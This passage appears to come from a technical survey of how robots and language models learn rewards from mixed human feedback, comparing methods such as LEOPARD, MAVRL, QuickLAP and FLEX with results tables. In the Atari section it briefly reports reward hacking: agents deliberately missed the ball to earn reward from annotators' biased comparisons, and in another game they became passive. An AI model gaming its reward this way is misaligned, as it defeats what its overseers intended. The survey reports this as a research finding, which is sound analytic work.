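Brown and colleagues tested staged training against their own method, LEOPARD, which uses both channels throughout. LEOPARD ranks each demonstration above everything the robot has done so far and fits these rankings together with the comparisons. The tasks were running with a simulated two-legged robot (Half Cheetah), walking along a cliff, making a lunar landing and controlling a four-legged robot (Ant). Software supplied all the feedback. The table gives the average true reward at the end of training. For the two rival methods, it uses the best of four training lengths.

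| Method | Half Cheetah | Cliff | Lunar landing | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, both channels | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Demonstrations, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| Demonstrations only, twice as many | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

The rival methods in the bottom two rows learn from demonstrations in the same way, but one adds a second stage of comparisons. That method scored lower on all four tasks, though the gap for Half Cheetah is small enough to be chance. Forgetting could explain the lower scores, but so could having only half as many demonstrations.

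Avoiding stages is only one source of LEOPARD's advantage. It also used rankings among the demonstrations, which its rivals couldn't, and it learns from demonstrations by a different method. Adding a second channel didn't always improve LEOPARD's own results either. With demonstrations alone, again twice as many, it scored −34 on the lunar landing and 3,000 with Ant, both higher than with the mixture.

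### Demonstrations and comparisons in nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran an early large test of mixed feedback in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. The researchers used the score to measure the results and, in most experiments, to simulate the person making comparisons.

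An expert game tester first recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent learned to imitate these and then played by itself, and an annotator compared 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips from its play. A reward model learned from the comparisons, and the agent trained on the model's scores. The annotator kept comparing new clips as the agent changed, up to a total of 6,800 comparisons. At the paper's assumed rate of 750 an hour, this takes about nine hours.

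In some versions, the demonstrations also supplied comparisons. The software paired each of the first 1,000 clips with a clip from the expert and automatically labelled the expert's as better. These labels made up two-thirds of the reward model's data at first. Their share fell to 13% by the time the annotator had made all 6,800 comparisons, without anyone adjusting a coefficient.

The demonstrations also influenced the agent in a third way. Throughout training, an extra loss with a fixed coefficient of 1 pushed the agent to value the expert's actions above all others by a set margin. The effect of this margin depended on the reward model's scale, since a margin of 1 matters less when rewards are larger. Ibarz and colleagues fixed the scale at a value they found by experiment.

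Demonstrations made some of the games learnable. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents trained only on comparisons made no progress. Points are rare in these games, so most pairs of clips contain none, and the annotator has no reason to prefer either clip. In *Q\*bert*, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

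In the racing game *Enduro*, however, demonstrations lowered the agents' scores. The expert averaged only 641 points. Agents trained on 6,800 comparisons alone scored about 1,600, while those that also used demonstrations and automatic labels scored about 1,200. Extra comparisons raised the score only without demonstrations, which pulled the agent back towards the expert's play. Automatic labels also lowered scores in *Breakout*, where the expert never used the best strategy of tunnelling through the wall of bricks and bouncing the ball behind it.

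In *Private Eye*, by contrast, agents that only imitated the expert did well, and adding comparisons seriously hurt their play unless the researchers also used the automatic labels. With those labels and all the comparisons, the agents scored about 52,000, compared with the expert's 72,415. The comparisons probably hurt their play by producing a poor reward model, which drew the agents away from good imitation.

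No single coefficient suited all the games. When the researchers phased out the imitation loss, scores rose in *Enduro* but fell in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The expert was far better at some games than others, so a system that estimated the expert's reliability in each game might have adjusted the coefficient automatically.

Some experiments used human contractors instead of software. They mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which made little difference in most games but did significant harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The reward model had some protection, because it assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answered at random:

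P = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

This is the η model from the previous section with η set to 0.95, so even this largely hand-set system contained a small error model. The formula limits the effect of a single wrong label because the predicted probability of any answer never falls below 5%.

The contractors also made consistent errors, which the formula doesn't cover. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. Human comparisons gave clearly worse results than simulated ones in these three games and better results only in *Beamrider*.

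### Turning everything into comparisons

Mehta and Losey apply the idea behind automatic labels to every channel, so that one reward model can learn from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. The software compares demonstrations, like corrections, with slightly bent copies of the path, and the model learns directly from the comparisons people make. The system then adds the three losses:

total loss = demonstration loss + correction loss + comparison loss

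The formula has no coefficients, so the weights depend on how many comparisons the software puts into each loss. If it makes 30 from one demonstration and 10 from one correction, the demonstration has three times the weight. Mehta and Losey gave the three channels equal importance in their experiments and did not report results for other ratios.

Mehta and Losey first tested their method with simulated people teaching a robot arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Each person gave six inputs. Two inputs from each of the three channels led to significantly lower regret than six from one channel or three from each of two. The method also performed about as well as a Bayesian system that already had the relevant features, such as the distance to the laptop (p = 0.548), though finding no detectable difference doesn't show that the two are equal. In further tests with known features,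 some rival methods that relied on those features did better than theirs, but those rivals did worse when features were missing.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, with five people on each of three tasks. Each person used the combined method and three alternatives, again with six inputs per method. The combined method had the lowest regret when the goal was to keep the arm away from the person. On the other two tasks, it beat two of the three alternatives. People also rated it the best learner, though they didn't find it significantly easier to teach.

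One of the alternatives was Ibarz and colleagues' Atari method, given two demonstrations and four comparisons. That method normally uses thousands of comparisons, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform with more data. The experiment shows that a hand-set mixture can work with very little feedback. But it changed both the learning method and the channels, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the weights.

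What the robot learns also depends on which alternatives the software compares with a demonstration. Metz and colleagues use random behaviour, which worked better in their experiments than other imperfect runs. In the coffee task, a random path would probably spill the drink, so almost any sensible reward function would score the person's path higher. Comparing the person's path with a slightly bent copy reveals more about the exact distance to keep from the laptop. But Brown and colleagues point out that using only nearby paths ignores the fact that a demonstration is also better than most other paths.

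LEOPARD avoids some of the arbitrary weighting by treating a demonstration as one choice from a set that includes all the robot's runs. Adding runs to this set increases the demonstration's weight much more slowly than adding separate comparisons would. The method still assumes that demonstrations are better than anything the robot does now or later. If the robot outperforms the demonstrator, as the agents did in *Enduro*, the reward model learns to score the robot's best behaviour too low.

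### Averaging separate reward models

Engineers can also train a reward model for each channel and average the scores. Each model can then use whatever loss suits its feedback, but the scores may be on different scales. Suppose a model trained on comparisons scores the detour 2 points above the direct path, and a model trained on ratings scores the direct path 3 points above the detour. A plain average favours the direct path. But if the first model's scores typically vary by 0.5 and the second's by 3, dividing each gap by its model's typical variation gives 4 and 1, and the average then favours the detour.

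In preliminary experiments, Metz and colleagues normalized each model's scores before combining them, by subtracting their running average and dividing by their standard deviation. This gives the models equal influence regardless of their accuracy. After rescaling, the scores of a model trained on meaningless feedback would have the same spread as those of a model trained on perfect feedback.

Those experiments used the Half Cheetah runner and up to four kinds of simulated feedback at a time. Every pair of channels that excluded corrections did better than either channel alone. Corrections were the weakest channel, and combinations that included them did worse.

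Their main experiments combined all six channels, using either a plain average or one weighted by the inverse of each model's uncertainty. To measure uncertainty, they trained each reward model to make several slightly different predictions and calculated the standard deviation of those predictions. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for one channel and 2 for another, their weights are 80% and 20%. The weights can change with the situation, so a channel counts for less where its model has little relevant data.

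On Half Cheetah, the ensemble matched the best of the six channels and clearly beat their average, but on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, it did no better than the average. Metz and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty estimates used for weighting may have been poorly calibrated. Uncertainty weighting also can't detect bias, since predictions that agree with one another can all be wrong.

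Studies of other kinds of reward models also show that including a weak one can make the results worse. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) combined ratings, rankings and comparisons made by small language models with FLIP, its own scoring method. An equal vote among the four scored 20.4 on a test of reward models, while FLIP alone scored 34.5. All the judgements came from AI, and the three weaker methods could outvote FLIP. In *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which trains models to fill in missing parts of images, removing a weak reward model from the average improved the results, even though it made the ensemble less diverse.

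*BaseReward* (2025) averaged the scores of reward models that judge responses to text and images, which substantially improved performance. More elaborate ways of combining the scores had no clear advantage. Adding another model trained only on text raised the average score on text tasks from 80.7 to 82.7. Equal weights seem to work well when every model is reasonably good and the models have different strengths.

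### Why engineers still set weights by hand

Hand-set mixing is simple to build and extend. A new channel needs only its own loss or reward model, and engineers don't have to describe how people choose words or decide when to intervene. It also scales to large neural networks. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents directly on game images for 50 million steps, whereas an exact Bayesian calculation would have to consider every reward function such a network could represent.

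A plain average can also be safer than an inaccurate error model. If a Bayesian system greatly overestimates the β of one channel, that channel can override all the others. In a plain average of six rescaled reward models, each model has a sixth of the weight, regardless of its confidence. A faulty channel can still do harm, as the corrections did in Metz and colleagues' preliminary experiments, but the others limit its influence.

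Systems with hand-set weights still make assumptions about errors. A standard comparison loss fixes β at 1 on the reward model's scale, and a squared-error loss for ratings treats every rating as equally noisy. Engineers don't have to justify these assumptions or check them against people's actual mistakes.

Methods that mix channels without an error model still need some way to choose the coefficients, and coefficients that work well under some conditions may not under others. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) tested weighted sums in a related problem, making a trained robot follow a requested route. A weight of 1 worked best when the steering adjustments were small, but performance fell to 55.6% when they were four times larger. A weight of 0.1 handled the large adjustments but did worse with the small ones.

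In Atari games, researchers can try several settings and keep the one with the highest score. A household robot has no such score for what its owner wants. Its engineers would have to tune the weights on tasks where they already know the goal, and they need the same kind of task to calibrate β.

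## Which approach does better in direct tests?

A fair test would give each approach the same feedback and change only how it sets the weights. Most experiments also change the feedback channels or the learning method, so a higher score may have little to do with better weights.

### How MAVRL learns from four channels at once

*MAVRL*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies Bayesian weighting to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. Instead of calculating the posterior exactly, the paper's method trains a neural network to approximate it, a technique called amortized variational inference. Each round of training has five steps:

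1. The reward network takes a situation and an action, and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. For one square of a grid, it might output a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3.
2. The software draws a random reward from each of these bell curves.
3. A second network estimates Q, the total reward the robot can still earn after each action. The error models for demonstrations and stops need Q, and an exact calculation would mean solving a new reinforcement-learning problem every time the reward network changed.
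4. Each channel's error model gives the log-likelihood of its feedback under those rewards and Q values, and the software adds up the results.
5. The software adjusts both networks to increase the total.

The full objective has two more terms:

objective = sum of each channel's average log-likelihood − λ₁ × distance from the prior + λ₂ × consistency

The prior for every reward is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The distance from the prior (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is 0 if the network's output matches it, and 2.3 if the output has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Training therefore favors confident outputs only where the feedback supports them.

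The consistency term keeps the two networks in agreement. If Q is 5 before a step and 4 after it, and future rewards count 90% as much as present ones, the step itself should be worth 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. The objective falls if the reward network's estimate is far from 1.4.

On small grids, the network learned different things from each channel. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's route but left most other squares uncertain. Comparisons covered more squares, but some squares got high rewards just because the recorded runs often passed through them. Ratings identified the goal, and stops marked the dangerous areas. Using all the channels together, the network could closely reconstruct the true reward function.

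### Averaging and sampling as alternatives

*MAVRL* reports results for three small grids and three control tasks, all with simulated feedback. A score of 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour. The table compares the joint model with the best single channel of the four and with an average of separately trained reward models.

| Grid | Best single channel | Average of separate models | Joint model, four channels |
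|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 84.1 | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Sparse reward | 95.0 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Trap | 78.3 | 47.3 | 95.3 |

These figures come from separate tables in the paper, so a gap of a few points means little. But on the cliff and trap grids, the average did far worse than both the joint model and the best single channel. One likely reason is that a model trained on a single channel produces only guesses where that channel has no data, and averaging mixes those guesses with better-informed estimates. In the joint model, when one channel has no evidence about a square, the others determine its reward.

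The learned reward functions also worked better under new conditions. The researchers added random actions to the grids, changed the proportions of a double pendulum, and strengthened the gravity and wind in a lunar landing task. They then retrained the agents without updating the learned rewards. Agents trained on rewards from all four channels lost less performance than agents that used one channel or only imitated the expert.

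The paper also compares MAVRL with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower way to do Bayesian inference. MCMC starts with one candidate reward function and repeatedly tries small changes, accepting or rejecting each new candidate according to how well it explains the feedback. After many steps, the candidates it has visited approximate the posterior. On the grids, MAVRL took 4.5 to 4.9 seconds, more than 30 times faster than MCMC, which took about 155 seconds.

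That saving applies to a single run and excludes tuning. For each grid and combination of channels in one set of tests, the researchers ran at least 125 trials of 20 runs each, or 2,500 runs. The final experiments used about 270,000 hours of processor time.

### The same amount of feedback for every combination

Adding a channel usually also adds data. In one version of the grid tasks, a single channel supplied 1 demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings or 256 stops, while the mixture had all 385 pieces of feedback. The extra data could explain why the joint model beat the single channels, but not why it beat the averaged models, which had the same advantage.

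*MAVRL* therefore includes a test in which every combination of channels got the same amount of feedback, 64 pieces in total or 256 for the lunar landing. An automatic search determined how to divide the pieces between the channels.

| Task | Best single channel | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Sparse-reward grid | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
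| Double pendulum | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Balancing a pole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar landing | 115.7 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

With the extra data gone, the four-channel mixture had no clear advantage over the best single channel on any task. It clearly lost on the trap grid. On the sparse-reward grid the standard errors are above 10 points, so its deficit there could be chance. The pendulum and the pole were too easy to separate the combinations. (Scores can exceed 100 because the agent trained on the true reward was only approximately optimal.)

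Two channels often worked better than four. The same pair came first on both the cliff and sparse-reward grids, though it scored only 55.5 on the trap grid. In principle, the search could have matched any pair by giving the other two channels almost no data. It may have failed because it had more settings to tune, or because the objective averages within each channel, so a channel with two pieces of feedback can have as much total influence as one with 60.

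The table lists the best single channel for each task, chosen with hindsight, which favours single channels. The channel that came first on the sparse-reward and trap grids scored only 47.5 on the lunar landing, where the mixture scored 112.4. An engineer who doesn't know which channel suits a task may therefore prefer a mixture.

An equal number of pieces of feedback also doesn't mean equal effort, since a full demonstration and a comparison of two ten-step clips each count as one piece.

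In the trap grid, the ranking of combinations also depended on the measure of success. The four-channel mixture recovered the true reward function more accurately than any other combination, on a measure that ignores differences that don't affect the best behaviour. Yet seven of the other ten combinations produced agents that earned more reward. Apparently, small errors in some squares can reduce an agent's reward more than larger errors in others.

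### Does MAVRL remove the need for manual weights?

The paper attributes each channel's influence to "the assumed noise models", which include a β for comparisons, a β for demonstrations and a number for how patient the supervisor is. The published training algorithm updates the reward and Q networks but not these numbers. A summary for general readers on the conference website is worded less carefully and states that the model "figures out for itself how much each feedback type should count".

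*MAVRL*'s main tests assumed the same values that generated the feedback. On the grids, for example, β was 5 for comparisons and 10 for demonstrations in both the simulated person and the model. Nobody would know the right values for a real person, and a wrong value for demonstrations at least halved the score on two of the three grids.

The researchers also tuned λ₁ and λ₂, the division of feedback in the equal-budget test, and whether to use importance weighting, choosing the settings that earned the most true reward. They tuned the rival methods the same way, so this needn't favour MAVRL, but it probably makes all the scores higher than they would be for a household robot, whose engineers can't measure the true reward.

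MAVRL replaces loss coefficients with noise parameters. Engineers still have to find these parameters, but they can measure them directly through calibration, whereas choosing a coefficient usually requires training the whole system several times.

### QuickLAP's changing weight for language

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) learns from people who correct a robot arm or a car by hand while saying what is wrong. It calculates a new weight for each remark and each feature, whereas a fixed β for language would give a vague remark the same weight as a precise one.

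A language model reads the remark along with a description of how the correction changed each feature. It then makes three estimates for every feature: whether the remark concerns it, how much its weight in the reward function should change (μ), and how confident the language model is in that change. The software converts high confidence into a small variance, σ², and low confidence into a large one. Rearranged slightly, the update for each feature is

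change in weight = (1 − w) × v × ΔΦ + w × μ, where w = v / (v + σ²)

ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature, and v is the variance of the system's prior for the weight. v is large when the remark concerns the feature, which lets the weight move freely, and close to zero otherwise, so the weight barely moves. The push alone would change the weight by v × ΔΦ, so the formula averages the change suggested by the push with the change suggested by the words. This is inverse-variance weighting, as in the mug-height example.

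Suppose someone pushes the arm 1 unit farther from the laptop, v is 1, and the language model outputs an increase of 2 in the laptop's weight. If the person said "Stay away from the laptop", σ² might be 1/9. Language then gets 90% of the influence, and the weight rises by 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. If they only said "Stay away", σ² might be 4. Language then gets 20%, and the weight rises by 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.

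The same push may also accidentally bring the mug 1 unit closer to the person. The remark doesn't concern that feature, so v might be 0.01, and the push changes that feature's weight by at most 0.01. This protects the robot from unintended lessons like those Losey and colleagues found in their simulated pushes.

The formula treats the push and the language model's estimate as separate evidence. But the language model's input already includes what the push did, so a misleading push could count twice.

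Abi Nader and colleagues first tested the system with simulated people. The table gives the error in the learned feature weights, where lower is better.

| Method | Robot arm avoiding a block | Car passing a cone and a puddle |
|---|---|---|
| Push only | 0.102 | 0.594 |
| Language selects the features, the push sets the amounts | 0.100 | 0.303 |
| QuickLAP | 0.044 | 0.076 |

The paper's main reported result is an error reduction of over 70%. In this driving scenario, QuickLAP reduced the error by 87% compared with pushes alone and by 75% compared with the method in the middle row. On the robot arm, the reduction was about 56%. The driving result depended heavily on wording, with a standard error across phrasings (0.109) larger than the average error.

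In simulation, a version that used the language model's estimate and ignored the push in the update did just as well as the full system. Its error was 0.043 on the arm and 0.202 in the most complex driving scenario, where the full system's error was 0.206. The simulated remarks referred clearly to the robot's features, so the push added little information.

Results with real people were different. In a pilot study, 12 experts corrected a real robot arm, and again both versions did about equally well and better than pushes alone. Then 15 non-experts used a steering wheel and their voice to teach a simulated car. The full system had significantly lower error than language alone (p = 0.015) or steering alone (p = 0.040), and participants ranked it above both. They found it more understandable and more collaborative than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

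These participants often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any one feature. One person said "stay away" while mistakenly steering towards the obstacle. According to Abi Nader and colleagues, the confidence weighting kept the system from learning the wrong lesson in that case, though they didn't measure how well it handles contradictions in general.

The study with non-experts is good evidence for combining the two channels, but weaker evidence for changing the weight, because no version of the system used both channels with a fixed w. Abi Nader and colleagues also assume that the language model's confidence scores are reasonably accurate, and they leave tests with altered scores to future work.

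### Using both channels throughout

LEOPARD, which learns from demonstrations and comparisons together, beat staged training on all four tasks from the previous section. Brown and colleagues also tested Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences (AILP), another method that uses both kinds of feedback throughout training. If avoiding stages were enough to beat staged training, AILP should have beaten it too.

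Using the best setting for each method, AILP scored higher on only two tasks, the lunar landing (−684 against −1,720) and the four-legged Ant robot (150 against −766). It scored lower with the Half Cheetah runner (25 against 1,540) and on the cliff walk (−172 against 1). LEOPARD's lead is therefore probably due in large part to how it interprets the feedback.

LEOPARD turns a ranking into a series of choices. Suppose a person gives two demonstrations, C and B, and ranks C higher, while the robot has made two poor attempts. The method treats C as the person's choice from all four trajectories, and B as their choice from B and the two attempts. If the reward model scores C at 3, B at 2 and each attempt at 0, then at β = 1 the probabilities are

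P(C) = e³ / (e³ + e² + 1 + 1) = 68%

P(B) = e² / (e² + 1 + 1) = 79%

Their product is 54%. If the product for all the feedback is above 50%, the reward model must agree with every ranking, because scoring two ranked trajectories in the wrong order would push at least one factor, and therefore the product, below 50%.

A simpler formula lacks this guarantee. It adds the demonstrations together and measures only how likely the person is to choose one of them over the robot's attempts. A high score for C is enough to make that likelihood high, even if B scores below the attempts. If the robot has to learn B on the way to C, it may never reach C, since each step towards B lowers its reward. Brown and colleagues prove that this can happen.

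The cliff results may overstate how well staged training performed, because the researchers excluded runs with extremely low rewards. This removed 7 of the 16 runs for staged training at its best setting and 2 of the 16 for LEOPARD.

They also varied the mixture while keeping the amount of feedback similar. Replacing half of the good demonstrations with deliberately bad ones, labelled as such, cut LEOPARD's score from 5,020 to 2,870 on Half Cheetah and from 3,000 to 754 on Ant. No mixture was best on every task. As in *MAVRL*'s equal-budget test, adding a kind of feedback can lower performance if it replaces more useful feedback.

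### Different jobs instead of different weights

Engineers can avoid weighing two kinds of feedback against each other by using each for a different purpose. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to determine which features matter and demonstrations to determine how much.

The paper's system, FLEX, uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add the distance to the laptop as a feature, broaden that feature to the distance to any electronic device, and remove an irrelevant feature such as the distance to a wooden bowl. The robot then uses the choice formula to fit the weights of the remaining features to the demonstrations.

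Language therefore fully determines which features are included but doesn't affect their weights. If the language model wrongly removes the distance to the person, further demonstrations can't restore it. The paper acknowledges that a request to stay "even further away" from the laptop doesn't change the weight of the laptop feature, and that language models may misjudge unusual personal preferences.

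In seven scenarios on a simulated grid, the researchers compared FLEX with three other ways of editing features. They scored each route from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best possible).

| How language changes the list of features | Lowest score | Highest score | Score when all three edits are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Only removes features from a long list | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
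| Rewrites the whole list in one step | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| FLEX (adds, widens and removes) | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In a further test with a simulated robot arm, FLEX learned the intended reward function after one or two corrections and kept performing well as it received more, while the other methods got worse. Twelve people then typed their own corrections and rated FLEX significantly better than two of the other methods at understanding what they meant. These participants judged simulated movements, and experts provided the real-robot demonstrations in a separate analysis.

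None of these rival methods combined language and demonstrations by weighting them. The closest evidence comes from Abi Nader and colleagues, whose middle method also used language only to select features. Its error was more than twice that of the full system on the robot arm and about four times as high in the driving scenario. The middle method ignored useful information about amounts in the language used in those tests. But it had only a few pushes from which to learn the amounts, and a set of good demonstrations might have made up for the missing information.

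### What the tests compared

The table includes two experiments from the section on learning reliability, because they changed the weights while keeping the feedback the same.

| Test | Comparison | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MAVRL* | Joint Bayesian model or an average of separate models | Simulated | Joint model ahead on three grids, clearly on two |
| *MAVRL* | Joint model or MCMC | Simulated | Joint model over 30 times faster |
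| *MAVRL*, equal budget | Four channels or the best single channel | Simulated | Single channel clearly ahead on one grid; no clear win for four channels |
| Abi Nader and colleagues | Pushes and language, or either alone | Simulated, and 27 people | Both channels best for non-experts; language alone as good in simulation |
| Brown and colleagues | LEOPARD, AILP or staged training | Simulated | LEOPARD ahead on four tasks |
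| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* | Three kinds of feature edit or fewer | Simulated, and 12 people | Three kinds best |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Fitted β or a default of 1 | Simulated, and 7 people | Fitted β better when feedback was very noisy |
| Driss and colleagues | Learned or equal weights for training examples | People and a language model | Learned weights better |

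No published experiment seems to compare Bayesian weighting, learned reliability and hand-set mixing on the same feedback from the same people. The MAVRL experiments include no baseline that weights the same four error models with tuned loss coefficients, although MAVRL aims to replace such coefficients. Nobody seems to have compared MAVRL with LEOPARD or tested either on human feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also applies the choice formula to four channels, but it studies which feedback a teacher should provide.

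A fair test would have to compare QuickLAP with a method that gives language a fixed weight, and FLEX with one that lets language influence the weights as well as the list of features. It would also have to account for the data each method uses for calibration or tuning, since a method that gets 50 tasks with known goals has an advantage over one that gets 5.

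## How is mixed feedback used to train language models?

People can teach a language model through the same channels as a robot arm.

| Channel | What people do |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | Write an example answer |
| Comparison | Pick the better of two answers, or rank several |
| Correction | Edit the model's answer |
| Rating | Score an answer, or click on a thumbs-up or a heart |
| Language | Write a critique, or complain in their next message |

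Some of this feedback comes from paid annotators who follow written guidelines. The rest comes from users, who may click or complain for reasons that have little to do with the answer's quality.

### The usual order of training

Developers usually start by training the model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) surveys the many methods that followed.

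The last stage normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the model produced by the first stage. A stronger penalty preserves more of what the model learned from demonstrations, so the penalty's coefficient acts as a weight between the two kinds of feedback, even though developers mainly use it to keep training stable.

Ratings, edits and critiques can come at different points in this sequence. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) first trained its preference model on cheap data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia, then on comparisons made specifically to train it. The first stage reduced the number of these comparisons the model needed.

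Some researchers have merged the stages. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) trains on demonstrations and comparisons at once. This method beat staged training at every ratio of the two tested, such as 10,000 demonstrations to 5,000 comparisons, which fits Fernando and colleagues' proof that staged training can miss the best compromise. But another reward model scored the answers on the paper's main chatbot dataset, so people might not have noticed the improvement.

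*Inverse-RLignment* (2024) instead turns demonstrations into comparisons. It pairs each example answer with one from the untrained model and labels the example as better, much as Ibarz and colleagues did with Atari clips. On both of its tasks, training on these pairs worked better than using the same algorithm on annotators' comparisons. Imitating only the answers annotators preferred barely helped, perhaps because some of them were poor answers that had been compared with worse ones.

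### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

NVIDIA has published several datasets of human feedback. *HelpSteer* (2023) contains 37,120 answers rated by about 200 annotators. *HelpSteer2* (2024) contains 21,362 answers rated by about 1,000 annotators, who scored two answers to the same prompt one after the other to keep the scores consistent. Reward models trained on the first dataset got no more than 60% of a set of difficult comparisons right, while those trained on the second got over 80%. The prompts also changed, so more careful rating may explain only part of the gain.

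*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons of the same pairs of answers. Three to five annotators judged each pair, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", and wrote down their reasons. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most. They then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three differed widely, and the 22% whose average was a tie, leaving 7,118 pairs. Dropping the disputed pairs is a crude form of reliability weighting, with a weight of 0 for those pairs and 1 for the rest. Removing disagreements was bound to raise agreement, which went from 0.49 to 0.88 on a standard measure.

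The table shows how often reward models trained on each kind of feedback picked the better answer on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test comparisons.

| Feedback used for training | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, all counted equally | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| Comparisons with written reasons | 88.1 |
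| The same method without the written reasons | 90.0 |

The researchers multiplied the loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". These weights are coefficients of the kind described earlier, not values of β, and the researchers took them directly from the annotators' scale instead of estimating them. They also tried using the strength inside the choice formula to require a larger score gap for stronger preferences, but that did no better than equal weights (91.5).

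Ratings and comparisons did about equally well alone. Together they did slightly better, beating ratings alone by 0.7 points, or about 20 of the 2,985 test comparisons. One reason for the gain may be that when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues then moved the reward model's parameters further in the direction the comparisons had shifted them. They found the best distance by trial and error. It was 1.52 times the original shift, which raised the score to 94.1.

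The written reasons made the reward model worse. The researchers suspect that a model can learn why one answer is better more effectively on its own than by copying a person's explanation. They caution that the dataset was small and the reasons were unstructured.

A better mix of feedback may matter less than other training choices, such as the reinforcement-learning algorithm. With the same final reward model, one algorithm raised a chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a test with difficult questions, from 55.7 to 58.6, while another raised it to 85.0.

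### One edit as three kinds of evidence

Suppose a chatbot drafts an email and the user edits it before sending it. The final email is a demonstration, and it is also the preferred version in a comparison with the draft. The amount of editing is a rating of the draft, since a good draft needs few changes.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, show that the best way to interpret an edit depends on how thoroughly people edit. If someone fixes only the worst sentence, the result is a poor demonstration but still better than the draft. They had a language model play users with hidden tastes, such as a preference for brief bullet points. Thorough users corrected everything they disliked, while partial users corrected only some of it each time. The training data contained 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails for each kind of user.

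One version combined two of the readings by adding their objectives:

comparison objective + λ × demonstration objective

The researchers chose λ and other settings by testing several values on 200 edits kept out of training. The table gives the average amount of editing a thorough user then had to do, relative to the length of the answer, so lower is better.

| How the model learned | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
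|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both, with λ | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Demonstrations helped much more with summaries when the edits were thorough. For summaries, using both readings was far better than using either alone, but for emails with partial edits, it was no better than not training. Misra and colleagues suggest that the λ that looked best on the 200 held-out edits may not have been best in use.

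The method in the last row avoids choosing one λ in advance. It keeps all three trained models, tries each on new requests, and increasingly uses the one whose answers need the least editing. It never came first, but it was never more than 0.09 behind the best method. It can adapt to a new user only because it measures how much that user edits each answer.

### Critiques and follow-up messages

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had over 7,000 annotators write criticism of 81,642 answers and edit 14,461. They used the two kinds of feedback for different purposes, as FLEX does for robots. One model learned to write criticism, and another learned to edit answers in response to it. The first model then criticizes the chatbot's draft, and the second edits it before the user sees it.

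This raised the chatbot's score on Arena Hard from 85.0 to 87.0. To find out whether the criticism helped, the researchers also trained an editor that never saw any. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 86.4 for a similarly trained editor that saw criticism. The margin of error is about 1.5 points either way, so the benefit on hard questions is uncertain. On a test with easier questions, the editor without criticism scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4.

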